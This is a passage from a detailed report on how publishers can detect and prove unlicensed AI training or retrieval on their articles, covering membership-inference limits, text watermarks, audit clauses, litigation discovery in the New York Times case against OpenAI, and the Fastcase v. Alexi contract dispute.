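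Testers instead measure how often the existing model flags other articles, which is a different quantity. If half of all models trained without the dolphin article had a low loss on it anyway, while every comparison article always had a high loss, the measured false positive rate would be zero and the true rate 50 percent.

The usual choices of comparison set add problems of their own:

- Articles published after the model's training data ends are certainly unused, but they mention later events and people. A simple classifier can often tell the two groups apart without consulting the model at all, so a difference in scores may reflect only the date.
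- Articles from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike. But this test covers only a few weeks of a publisher's archive, and the developer may have collected that publisher's site a year earlier. Some developers also add later data without changing the official date.
- Unpublished drafts come from the same newsroom at the same time. However, a finished article usually reads better than its drafts, and publication changes what other people write.

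Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last point with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still predict the text of the real book better than that of a copy with the name changed to "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia mentions Harry Potter so often. Comparing the two results would wrongly suggest that the developer had trained on the novel.

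This argument also limits the earlier test that ranks a book's passages against 999 passages from later books. Its figure of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the later passages are "of the same kind", which a licensor can't show. The objection matters less when a model reproduces a long passage exactly, because the text could have continued in so many other ways.

Zhang and colleagues argue convincingly against presenting such a score to a judge as proof, but a licensor deciding whether to write a complaint can accept weaker evidence. Some licensors could also build a fair comparison in advance. A publisher with an unpublished or closely held archive could withhold a random tenth of it and deliver the rest, so that the two groups would differ only by chance. This won't work for a news site, because everything it publishes is already on the web.

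### The same story on other sites

News is especially hard to test because several sites often carry nearly the same text. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured this effect on a collection of news articles in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (September 2026). They fine-tuned 128 copies of an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, randomly including or excluding each tested article, and varied whether near-copies of it were in the training data.

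The test had a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent. When a model had been trained on a near-copy of an article but not on the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7 percent of the time. For articles with no near-copies, the false positive rate was 1 to 2 percent, so the test was working as designed.

These figures are enough to undo the worked example. If a share π of the publisher's articles has near-copies in the training data, the real false positive rate is:

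(1 − π) × 1% + π × 99.7%

If the developer used none of the 1,000 articles, but other sites had carried near-copies of 20 of them (π = 2 percent), the test would flag about 30, or 3 percent.

Removing duplicates doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues deleted articles that were at least 80 percent similar and trained again, but the test still flagged over 90 percent of the unused articles that had near-copies at least 50 percent similar left in the training data. A tester who knew all the copies could allow for them. With a family of eight near-copies and a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent, the actual rate was 70 percent when the tester knew of one copy and 6 percent when the tester knew of four. A small publisher is unlikely to be able to list every site that reposted its stories.

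The model did retain some trace of the exact article. When the training data contained near-copies in both cases, the score could tell whether it also contained the article itself with an AUC of 75 percent, compared with 98 percent for detecting the family of near-copies. Liu and colleagues therefore advise testers to report when a model was trained on the family, but to leave the question of the exact text to records such as signed manifests and access logs, or to inspection of the dataset.

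How much this hurts a licensor depends on how the licence defines "Articles". A finding about the family is almost no evidence of breach if the term covers only the delivered files, but much stronger evidence if it covers every copy. Even then, the near-copy might be an agency report that both sites had adapted and in which the licensor has no rights.

### Training on rewritten text

A developer can also train on paraphrased text. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (January 2026), Ertan, Böge and colleagues treat the dispute as one between a prosecutor who can query the model and an accused developer who may have rewritten its data, before a judge who can't see the data. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on text from five sources, then repeated the fine-tuning with versions of the text that other models had reworded.

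One study tested nine kinds of score for detecting whether a model was trained on a given text, including a control computed from the text alone. With a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, the average AUC of the other eight was 66 to 69 percent on the original text and 56 to 60 percent after rewording. The strongest score, which compares the target model with a second model, fell from between 84 and 92 percent to between 67 and 75 percent. When the rewriting also removed names, dates and document structure, the average was close to chance. Fine-tuning all the weights made training on reworded text easier to detect, with AUCs of 70 to 80 percent.

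Ertan and colleagues offer thin evidence for their claim that the models kept the knowledge even as the signal faded. On their question-answering measure, the untouched model scored 47.8, the model trained on the originals 49.5 and the model trained on paraphrases 52.8. Training on the originals hardly raised the score, so it is a poor measure of what the model learned from the paraphrases.

The fall in the AUCs matters more for a licence, because the model clause forbids training on Derived Material, such as questions and answers written from an article, and a licensor outside the company would struggle to detect that breach. Ertan and colleagues also point out that the judge in *Bartz* relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model.

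### Marked copies

A licensor can avoid having to find a fair comparison by planting something random in the text before anyone collects it, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. A news site could, for example, give each article a random nine-digit number or hide a meaningless string in the page's code.

The random element can also be the wording. An editor could find ten places in the dolphin article where two phrasings are equally good, such as "wants to bring" and "hopes to bring", and toss a coin at each. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. To keep the numbers round, suppose the company draws one version at random from a list of 1,000, publishes it and keeps the other 999 private. Later it calculates the suspect model's loss on all 1,000 and ranks them. If the model has never seen the published version, the chance that it ranks first is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if the company makes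 an accusation whenever the published version is among the top k of N versions:

false positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

This holds for any model. A model may strongly prefer "hopes to bring", but the coin toss did not depend on that preference, and only one version can come first. The tester therefore needs no comparison articles or retrained model. A company that checks 20 products this way should still expect about a 2 percent chance of making at least one false accusation.

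The company must make the draw at random and record it before the test, because otherwise it could choose the winner afterwards. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) does this with a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that the owner can open later but can't alter. The mark must also not spread into other people's writing, so a hidden string is safer than a phrase that other sites might quote.

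A publisher has to mark text before releasing it, so marking can't help with text that the developer has already collected. But the publisher can still mark old articles when it delivers them to a new licensee.

### One variant for each licensee

The same method can distinguish a licensed feed from a web copy, which ordinary membership inference can't do. Like Company would draw one version for its website and a different one for each licensee's feed. The results would then read as follows:

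| Version that Model X recognises | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Licensee's feed only | The developer trained on the feed, or on text that leaked from it |
| Website only | The developer trained on a web crawl or on someone else's copy |
| Both | The developer trained on both |
| Neither | The developer did not train on the articles, or the mark did not survive |

A "website only" result shows a breach of contract only if "Articles" covers copies that the developer finds elsewhere. The feed version also has a good chance of detecting the accidental fine-tuning on chat logs described earlier, but it would miss logs that contain only the model's paraphrased replies.

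Li and colleagues provide some support for the idea. They put up to 50 different marks into one fine-tuning set of 5,000 documents, and detection did not get worse as the number of marks grew. But each mark was in a separate group of documents, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model is trained on the same article with two different marks, as it would be if a developer held both the feed and the website.

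Deduplication makes that case harder. Software that finds two nearly identical dolphin articles will keep one, and if it keeps the website's, the feed mark disappears before training. The licensor could reduce this risk by including some articles in the feed that it never publishes on the open web. Marks can also leak. If Product Y shows users marked excerpts and they post them elsewhere, the licensee's mark may turn up in an unrelated developer's model.

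### Repetition, removal and access

One marked article is unlikely to leave a detectable trace, so the licensor has to repeat the mark. Researchers have tried several kinds of mark. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) examined long random codes from a programming site that were already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) tested made-up sentences that a publisher could hide across its pages. Li and colleagues use a two-part mark made of invisible characters. A model trained on the marked documents tends to produce the second part when the tester shows it the first.

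Shetty and colleagues, at JPMorgan, use a model to paraphrase each document ten times, then publish one of the versions. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, pick 250 random pairs of words and edit the text so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They then ask the model being tested for thousands of texts and check whether those pairs appear together more often than other pairs.

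| Mark | Amount needed in the tests | What the tester must see |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | One code stood out strongly after 12 occurrences | Word probabilities |
| Hidden sentence | Up to 1,000 repetitions | Word probabilities |
| Invisible characters | About 40 documents in a set of 1,000 | Answers only |
| Chosen paraphrase | 100 to 150 documents | Word probabilities |
| Word pairs | 1,000 short exam questions | Answers only, about 20,000 of them |

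Most commercial chatbots show only their answers, so the third column determines which marks a licensor can use on them. Both answer-only methods have so far worked on models that researchers fine-tuned on marked text. Li and colleagues make no claim about pretraining, where a publisher's archive is a tiny part of the data. The paraphrase method still worked after five billion tokens of further training in a 410-million-parameter model, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. A court could appoint an expert to obtain them, as Shetty and colleagues suggest, or the licence could require the licensee to provide them.

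Repetition makes a mark detectable but also easier to remove. Software that deletes repeated sentences will delete a trap sentence that appears 1,000 times, though this takes a lot of computation on a large collection. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov and Meeus, 2024) shows that changing a few words in each repetition can prevent this deletion. A model with 1.3 billion parameters memorised the varied sentences nearly as well as identical ones, and deduplication would be very unlikely to catch them.

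Invisible characters used as marks passed through six standard data-cleaning pipelines, but a developer who knows about them can strip them out with a line or two of code. The developer may have good reason to, because attackers can also hide instructions in invisible text. Rewriting the documents with another model also defeats this kind of mark. A licence could forbid deliberate removal, but a licensee that rewrites articles for other reasons would still remove many of the marks.

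For these reasons, a missing mark is weak evidence of innocence. A detected mark is strong evidence only if the test's stated error rate is correct, so that rate should be checked too. Huang and colleagues tested an earlier method called STAMP, which compares a published paraphrase with private ones, on models that had not seen the marked data. It raised false alarms more often than its stated rate. Shetty and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. On three of their four datasets, a model that had never seen the marked text still produced results that should occur by chance at most 2 percent of the time. They avoid false accusations by requiring a result that should occur by chance only once in 10,000 times, which seems wise. The simple ranking test does not have this problem, as long as the mark was drawn at random. Li and colleagues used it with 99 unused marks for comparison and detected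 96.7 percent of the real marks, with no false alarms.

### Marks that reveal retrieval

Some licensors worry instead about unlicensed retrieval. They may have licensed their data for training but not retrieval, or their retrieval licence may have ended. Others charge for each use and suspect that the operator keeps a copy and reuses it without paying. In *Rent-a-RAG*, Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues (2026) designed a mark for this last case, and it could also work for the other two.

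A planted document works poorly here because a retrieval system fetches only documents relevant to the question, and ordinary questions may never retrieve the planted one. The publisher therefore marks the real documents. A passage's embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The publisher chooses secret directions in that space, then uses a language model to rewrite each sentence several times, keeping versions that preserve the meaning and move the embedding slightly in a secret direction.

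To run an audit, the tester asks the product questions and cuts each answer into short overlapping stretches. The tester then matches every stretch to the most similar passage in the publishers' collections and discards any that fit two publishers about equally well. If the remaining stretches lean in one publisher's secret directions more than would be expected by chance, the answers probably draw on that publisher's documents.

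In the main test, which used invented documents from several publishers, the method found the reuse in every audit within 23 answers, whereas the earlier extraction test used 900,000 queries. It never implicated the wrong publisher. It worked even though the product paraphrased the documents, and after a further rewrite meant to hide the source. It also worked on real medical, legal and cybersecurity collections.

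The mark shows which text an answer drew on, but not where the product stored that text. While a licensee is still paying for retrieval, a hit can't show forbidden use until someone compares it with the bill. The licensor should also mark its website differently from its feed, or a live web search could produce a hit. After the licence ends, a hit on the feed's mark could come from an index that the developer never emptied, an old cached answer, a shared memory or the model's weights. The revised model clause forbids all of these, so the licensor can complain without knowing which one produced the hit.

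## Audits, records and proofs from inside the developer

A marked copy or a suspicious answer from a model may be enough to raise a dispute with a developer, but settling it usually requires the developer's own files. A licence can give the licensor several kinds of access to those files.

| Access | Good evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | Who takes responsibility for a statement | Whether the statement is true |
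| Usage report | How often a product fetched and showed the articles | Training, and any uses the developer left out |
| Dataset inventory | Which collections went into a training run | Copies of the articles inside a collection with another name |
| Independent auditor | Whether the records agree with each other and with a sample of the data | Anything that never reached the records |
| Direct inspection | Whether particular text is in the data | Datasets and runs that the developer did not produce |

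### Certificates and usage reports

A certificate costs almost nothing and gives the licensor a named person to hold responsible if it is false, but its value depends on what that person knows. For example, in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's designated witness declared under oath in May 2025 that it had no mechanism for searching a large set of chat logs for specific content. The court has combined the case with suits by four other news groups. In a sanctions motion filed in July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the witness's testimony in April 2026 contradicted his declaration, but redactions hide most of that testimony.

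Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had already found that he was not properly prepared for his first deposition, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). OpenAI replied to the sanctions motion in August by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The motion was still pending in September.

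Like Company should therefore ask for a certificate that lists the checks made, such as which datasets an engineer searched, for which web addresses, and when. An officer will probably make sure a search was done if they have to describe it.

Publishers who are paid by use also need a count of the uses. Brookings found that they generally lack one, although developers may hold useful figures. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, Microsoft recorded internally how much less often people clicked through to the publishers' sites from Copilot than from Bing search. The publishers cite those records in their lawsuit, but the numbers are blacked out in the public version of their brief.

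A useful report for Like Company would have one line per article per day, giving the number of times Product Y fetched the article, the number of times it showed any of it, the longest passage shown, and the clicks. Monthly totals would be much harder to check. With daily lines, the company can ask Product Y fifty questions about an old story that nobody else reads and then look for them in the report. If the developer leaves out one use in ten at random, the chance that all fifty appear is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent.

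The company would need to ask about 300 questions to be 95 percent sure of catching an omission of one use in a hundred. The Internet Licensing Collective could spread the questions across its members and check Yahoo's counts for all of them at once. The method works only for retrieval and display.

### An audit clause, piece by piece

An audit right lets the licensor or an agreed third party inspect the licensee's records or systems. With illustrative wording and figures, Like Company's might read:

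> *Auditor.* Licensor may appoint an independent auditor from the list in Schedule C. *Timing.* The auditor may inspect the Records once a year, and also within 30 days of a notice that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. *Records* means the dataset list and the starting and finished weights of every training run behind Model X, including fine-tuning; a log of each retrieval of an Article; and the results of any search or test that Licensee has already run for the Articles. Licensee shall keep the Records until two years after this licence ends, and shall let the auditor search the training data with the auditor's own software. *Confidentiality.* The auditor shall tell Licensor only whether Licensee has complied and, if not, which Articles it used, how and when. *Cost.* Licensor shall pay, unless the auditor finds a forbidden use or an underpayment of more than 5 percent. *Consequence.*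 If Licensee has not kept a Record, the parties shall presume that it would have shown the use that Licensor alleges, unless Licensee proves otherwise.

A developer won't let a publisher's staff browse its datasets, which may include a rival newspaper's licensed archive, so the audit clause appoints an outside auditor. The accountants who usually check royalties may never have searched a training set, so the list of approved auditors should include a firm that has.

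A yearly audit may miss records that are deleted quickly. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps chat logs in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. An auditor who came once a year would find only the last month easy to search. Keeping every chat for years would be bad for users' privacy, but each entry in the retrieval log can be limited to the article, the date and the number of words shown, without the user's question.

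The clause covers searches that the licensee "has already run" because of a dispute in the Times case. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI told the court it would have to build a new system to search its chats, even though an internal effort called Project Giraffe had already produced search tools and, by June 2023, a set of 78 million de-identified conversations. OpenAI told the court that the Giraffe analysis addressed a different question. Whoever is right, a licensor that starts by asking for existing test results could avoid much of the audit.

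The confidentiality term means Like Company must trust a short answer from the auditor. The term should at least require the auditor to keep its working papers in case a judge needs them. The 5 percent trigger for costs is common in royalty audits and suits retrieval, where the developer can miscount. For training, a single forbidden run is enough to make the developer pay for the audit.

Developers will object most to the last term. In American federal courts, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive the other side of them. The clause removes that requirement, which seems fair as long as the presumption covers only records that the contract names, since the developer agreed in advance to keep them.

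None of the public deals described earlier is known to include an audit right. Companies rarely announce that a partner may inspect their records, though, so the contracts may still contain one. Reach has an obvious reason to want an audit right, since Amazon pays it by use. The public agreement on song lyrics between Anthropic and the music publishers leaves the investigating to Anthropic.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

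The best public evidence of what an inspection involves comes from litigation. In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to one of the first inspection protocols, in a separate lawsuit by book authors. The authors' lawyers and experts could examine the datasets at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and a visitors' log first, and could take notes but not copy training data into them, as Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reported. In the Times case, the *Stipulation and Order* (2024) gave the data the strictest confidentiality label, "attorneys' eyes only", which let the newspaper's lawyers see it but not its editors.

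The Times first asked for the relevant documents in February 2024. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently and proposed a tightly controlled "sandbox" where the publishers could search them. The News Plaintiffs counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI's lawyers blamed a configuration change that the publishers had requested. The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself.

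The size of the data also made it slow to search. *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (Rao and Crudo, 2025) reports that the book authors cancelled a search for a single title because it was going to take more than six hours. At that speed, searching for 1,000 articles one at a time would take about 250 days. An audit clause should therefore require a searchable index, which the developer builds once. A judge may also limit what the other side can see, as in *Kadrey*, where the court confined the authors to Meta's refined datasets because the raw data was so much larger.

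The inspection in the Times case eventually produced results for individual articles. The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, and according to OpenAI's brief, the publishers' experts found 6.3 million of them in the training data. For the Times and the Daily News group, an article counts as present if at least 80 percent of its three-word sequences appear in the developer's copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. A 400-word article has 398 three-word sequences, so at least 319 must match. The rule allows for a missing headline or caption but is unlikely to match a rival's report of the same event.

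Finding licensed text in a developer's files does not show how the developer used it. The publishers say in their brief that OpenAI obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which contains more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the corpus, licensed it only for non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development. OpenAI says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the corpus, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The files alone cannot resolve this dispute over the licence's use restriction, so someone would have to check the record of each training run.

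### Twenty million conversations

Chat logs are evidence of what users saw. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. It argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99 percent of the chats had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and it offered to search them itself. Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

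According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample covers consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and business conversations. National Law Review lists three protections for users that Judge Wang relied on: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a standing order restricting how the parties use the evidence.

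OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI delivered a more readable version on 22 January 2026, a week before fact-gathering in the case ended. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it installed its filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

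OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the logs of 20 million chats, a rate of 0.00012 percent, and that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages it mentions were 29 and 43 words long, so almost all the reproductions would have stayed within Like Company's 40-word limit.

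Even at that low rate, every ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions if the sample is representative. The publishers deny that it is. They say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the chosen chats because it had deleted them and another 731,402 because of a processing error, which left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. Judge Wang had ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep logs that it would otherwise delete. That duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

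The publishers' experts also tested the models, including some versions that the public cannot use, with over 250 million prompts. OpenAI says the tests showed partial copying of less than 2.6 percent of the works concerned. If that share applied to the Times's six million articles, as many as 157,000 could be partially copied. An audit clause should state whether it covers logs, tests like these, or both.

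By July 2026 the publishers had counted at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings over this evidence. OpenAI said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on its side of the process. Like Company's whole licence might be worth less than the cost of a single motion. All sides asked in September for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and were still waiting on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers have put off asking for judgment against OpenAI on retrieval and outputs until the court decides the sanctions motion.

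### What the law makes developers publish

Legislators have made some disclosure compulsory, but they designed it for the general public. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The developer must name the large public datasets it used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. For commercially licensed data, the developer need only state whether it has signed licences with rights holders and for what kinds of content, such as text or images.

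If Like Company's licence forbids training and covers copies from the web, finding balatonkornyeke.hu on such a list would be close to an admission of breach. Its absence would mean little, because a small regional site could easily fall outside the top 10 percent. The licensed feed could not be identified in any case, because a developer gives the same answer, "yes, text", whether it has one licence or forty.

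California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether any of the material is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. It can be too general to show whether a developer kept its promise to Like Company, because "public web pages and licensed third-party data, some of it copyrighted" would be true of nearly every large model.

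The laws are more useful as a starting point for drafting. A developer needs a detailed internal inventory to prepare either summary properly, so a licence can require the developer to share the entries that concern the licensor.

### Technical proofs

A developer could also offer evidence that is hard to fake. Most schemes start with a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short fingerprint that changes completely if someone alters a comma. Before training, the developer hashes every document, puts the hashes in order, and combines them in pairs until only one is left, called the root. For four documents with hashes h₁ to h₄:

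root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

Before the training run starts, the developer gives the licensor the Merkle root of its sorted list of document hashes, and it can't change the list afterwards without changing the root. The developer can show that a document is on a list of a billion by revealing only about 30 hashes. Because the list is sorted, it can also show that an article is missing by producing the two neighbouring entries between which the article's hash would fall.

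Rao and Crudo suggest a simpler version for lawsuits, in which the developer hands over hashes or an index and the other side searches for its works. But data cleaning alters text. If software removed the headline from the dolphin article before the developer hashed it, even an honest search would miss the article. Both sides would have to clean the text in the same way, or hash short runs of words, as output filters do.

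A signed training log records the root, the software, and the hashes of the weights before and after each run. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so the developer can't change an old entry without detection, but it can still record false information when it first writes an entry.

Secure hardware makes records harder to falsify. Some processors, including recent Nvidia data-centre chips, can measure the software they load and sign the measurement with a key the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation. If the software is a known program that reads only documents on the list, the licensor no longer depends entirely on the developer's word. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical chatbot queries, but training across thousands of chips could slow down more. A bigger worry is that the developer has physical control of the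 machines. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract attestation keys from servers.

Another approach is to repeat part of the training. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 that developers save the weights at intervals and record the order of the data, so that a checker can rerun some of the stretches between saves. Rerunning 10 stretches out of 1,000 takes about 1 percent of the original computation. If 100 of the stretches used unlisted text, the checker has about a 65 percent chance of rerunning at least one of them. If only one did, the chance is 1 percent. Anvith Thudi and colleagues also objected that a developer could sometimes find other documents that push the weights almost the same way and list those instead. This depends on the checker tolerating small differences, which it must do because large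 computations rarely repeat exactly.

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it followed the recorded training steps without revealing the data or the weights. Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, took 15 minutes to produce a proof for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. The finished proof took a fraction of a second to check. At 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a 70-billion-parameter language model is 7,000 times larger.

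Suppose the cost fell and everything worked. The log starts from random weights, no run's list contains the articles, and the last hash matches the weights that Product Y uses. Like Company would then know that the articles, in any form its search could recognise, had not changed Model X. It would not know whether the developer had trained another, unlogged model on them. That model could have written synthetic questions that appear on Model X's list as new documents with no apparent link to the articles, or the developer could sell it under another name. To rule this out, an auditor would have to account for all the work done on every chip the developer uses, and a regional news site could not realistically negotiate such an audit.

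### Lost licence terms on Hugging Face

All these records depend on someone knowing which terms apply to each dataset. That knowledge is often missing on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models and datasets, where only 7.1 percent of models declare their training datasets. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (*Don't Trust the Label*, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub. In 62.3 percent of them, at least one link had no declared licence.

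Where every link did have a licence, conditions rarely survived. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, reached the application in 95.1 percent of cases. Every type of licence with stronger conditions, such as a ban on commercial use or a duty to share derived works on the same terms, survived in fewer than 7 percent. The Wikipedia dataset's terms survived in 86 of the 4,849 chains that began with it. The wukong100m dataset prohibits commercial use, but none of the 89 models trained on it carries the restriction.

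These figures measure lost labels, which are not necessarily breaches. Whether a model must inherit the terms of its training text is unsettled, and fair use may cover the training anyway. The sample also leaves out the roughly 93 percent of models whose developers declare nothing.

Even permissive licences usually require the licence text and copyright notice to stay with the work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5 percent of permissively labelled datasets lacked the full licence text. Among models trained on datasets that did have a complete licence and notice, only 27.59 percent kept the notice. A publisher that releases an archive freely on condition of credit will therefore probably not be credited.

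Wrong labels can also mislead an auditor. The pirated collection Books3 circulated under the permissive MIT licence, so a dataset inventory listing "Books3, MIT" would show no problem. The auditor has to search the text as well as read the labels. Two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record the datasets behind a model, much as software companies list their components, but no tool fills them in automatically.

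Jewitt and colleagues recommend that owners who want their conditions to hold use contracts or gated access, where each user must accept the terms before downloading. Users can still break the terms, but the owner has a list of who accepted them.

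## What happens when a licensee is accused of breach

A marked copy, an audit or a customer's remark can start a dispute. The licensor then has to show that the contract forbade what the licensee did and that a court can grant a useful remedy. Few disputes over AI licences become public. The fullest record so far comes from *Fastcase v. Alexi*, a lawsuit in the federal court in Washington, D.C., between a legal publisher and an AI company that licensed its collection of court opinions. The parties redacted much of their filings but quoted the disputed clauses.

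### A licence for legal memos

Fastcase sells lawyers a searchable database of American law, in competition with Westlaw, and licenses the data to other companies. Alexi, a Toronto start-up then called Alexsei, signed a licence with Fastcase on 6 December 2021, with a term running to the end of 2026. Alexi paid $240,000 a year for court opinions and a daily feed of new ones, according to its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026).

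Fastcase's *Counter-Defendants' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the main terms of its contract with Alexi. The recitals, the background statements at the start of the contract, described the data as being for Alexi's "legal memos". The operative clause limited Alexi to "internal research purposes" and ruled out "commercial purposes" and any purpose "competitive with Fastcase". Another clause barred Alexi from selling, licensing, publishing, copying or otherwise distributing the data without written consent. Either side could end the contract if the other committed a material breach and failed to cure it after 30 days' written notice.

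| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Alexi sells memos that its software helps to write and its staff review, usually within hours |
| October 2023 | Instant Memos removes the human review and delivers in about 200 seconds |
| February 2024 | Alexi adds a chat product |
| January 2025 | Advanced Legal Reasoning (ALR) lets customers ask questions and follow-ups in one search bar |
| 30 June 2025 | Clio, a legal software company, agrees to buy Fastcase's parent, vLex, for $1 billion |
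| 27 October 2025 | Alexi receives a notice of breach |
| 26 November 2025 | Fastcase ends the contract and sues |
| December 2025 | Fastcase stops the daily feed; the judge refuses Alexi emergency relief |
| June 2026 | Both sides ask for judgment without a trial on the contract claims |

### How Fastcase found out

Fastcase says it learned of the change in spring 2025, when its sales staff were calling small law firms and heard that Alexi's representatives were advertising Fastcase's database as the source behind their product. An employee then read Alexi's website and social media posts and concluded that Alexi had become a research platform. Fastcase says it discovered the full extent of Alexi's copying only after it sued.

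Alexi (2026) answers that the only document Fastcase can produce from that spring is an April chat that doesn't mention a breach. It adds that a vLex executive took out a trial subscription in September 2023 and received a memo with the links Fastcase now objects to. Fastcase could have cheaply followed what its licensee was selling by checking a trial account once a year.

Alexi doesn't deny using the data. The dispute is about whether the contract allowed that use, so none of the detection methods described earlier would have settled it.

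### Who does the research

Alexi says its research is internal because only its own software searches the Fastcase data. Customers type a question and get a written analysis, but can't query the database themselves. The contract never uses the word "human". Fastcase also delivered the data in a format meant for software, and a lawyer could have bought a login to its ordinary website for $95 a month. At that price, Alexi's annual fee would have paid for more than 200 logins.

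Fastcase replies that "internal" means research by Alexi's own team. It argues that the word would exclude almost nothing if it covered everything that runs on Alexi's servers. In the old service, a researcher stood between the customer and the case law, whereas an ALR customer directs the research and refines it through follow-up questions.

Both readings have weaknesses, though Alexi's does give "internal" some meaning, because it would stop Alexi from letting customers search the raw database. Fastcase's reading depends heavily on human review, which Instant Memos had already lacked for two years by the time of the notice. Alexi says Fastcase's founder, Ed Walters, would not answer directly when asked under oath whether the contract required human review.

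Fastcase concedes in a footnote that training a tool would not in itself break the contract, provided that only Alexi's team used the tool, for research and to create memos. The licence therefore allows training but restricts how the licensee uses the resulting tool, the reverse of the model clause discussed earlier.

### Whether "commercial" can bar a commercial company

Neither side reads the ban on commercial purposes literally, since Fastcase knew that Alexi sold memos to law firms. A literal reading would have stopped Alexi from selling anything made with the data. Alexi says the ban covers only selling or sublicensing the data itself, and quotes a message in which the contract's drafter described the restrictions as including "bulk sale". Fastcase says the restrictions allowed paid memos but not a paid research platform, and that "include" introduces an example, not a complete list.

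Alexi seems to have the better argument on the word "commercial". The word does not distinguish a memo sold singly from an answer sold by subscription, so Fastcase has to rely on the recitals for that distinction. The ban on competing uses helps Fastcase more. Alexi's chief executive, Mark Doble, wrote online that Alexi was becoming "a legitimate alternative to incumbent legal research providers". Alexi replies that Fastcase never offered AI answers and has not identified any subscriber it lost.

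### Showing the text of a case

Alexi's memos at first linked to free copies of cases on Fastcase's website. Those links expired after 90 days, so in 2022 Alexi began showing the text of the cases from its own systems. Fastcase calls this copying, publishing and distributing, and says that people who are not customers can open a shared link. Alexi says that "publish" means distributing to the public, while its pages are behind a paywall and each link reaches a very small audience. It adds that nobody owns copyright in the opinions.

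The copying claim looks weak, because Alexi could not have used a daily data feed without storing it. The distribution claim is probably Fastcase's strongest, because "otherwise distribute any part" is broad enough to cover showing customers whole opinions. Doble says a Fastcase employee, Nina Jack, approved the display by telephone. Fastcase disputes this and points out that the contract required written consent.

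### Silence, notice and motive

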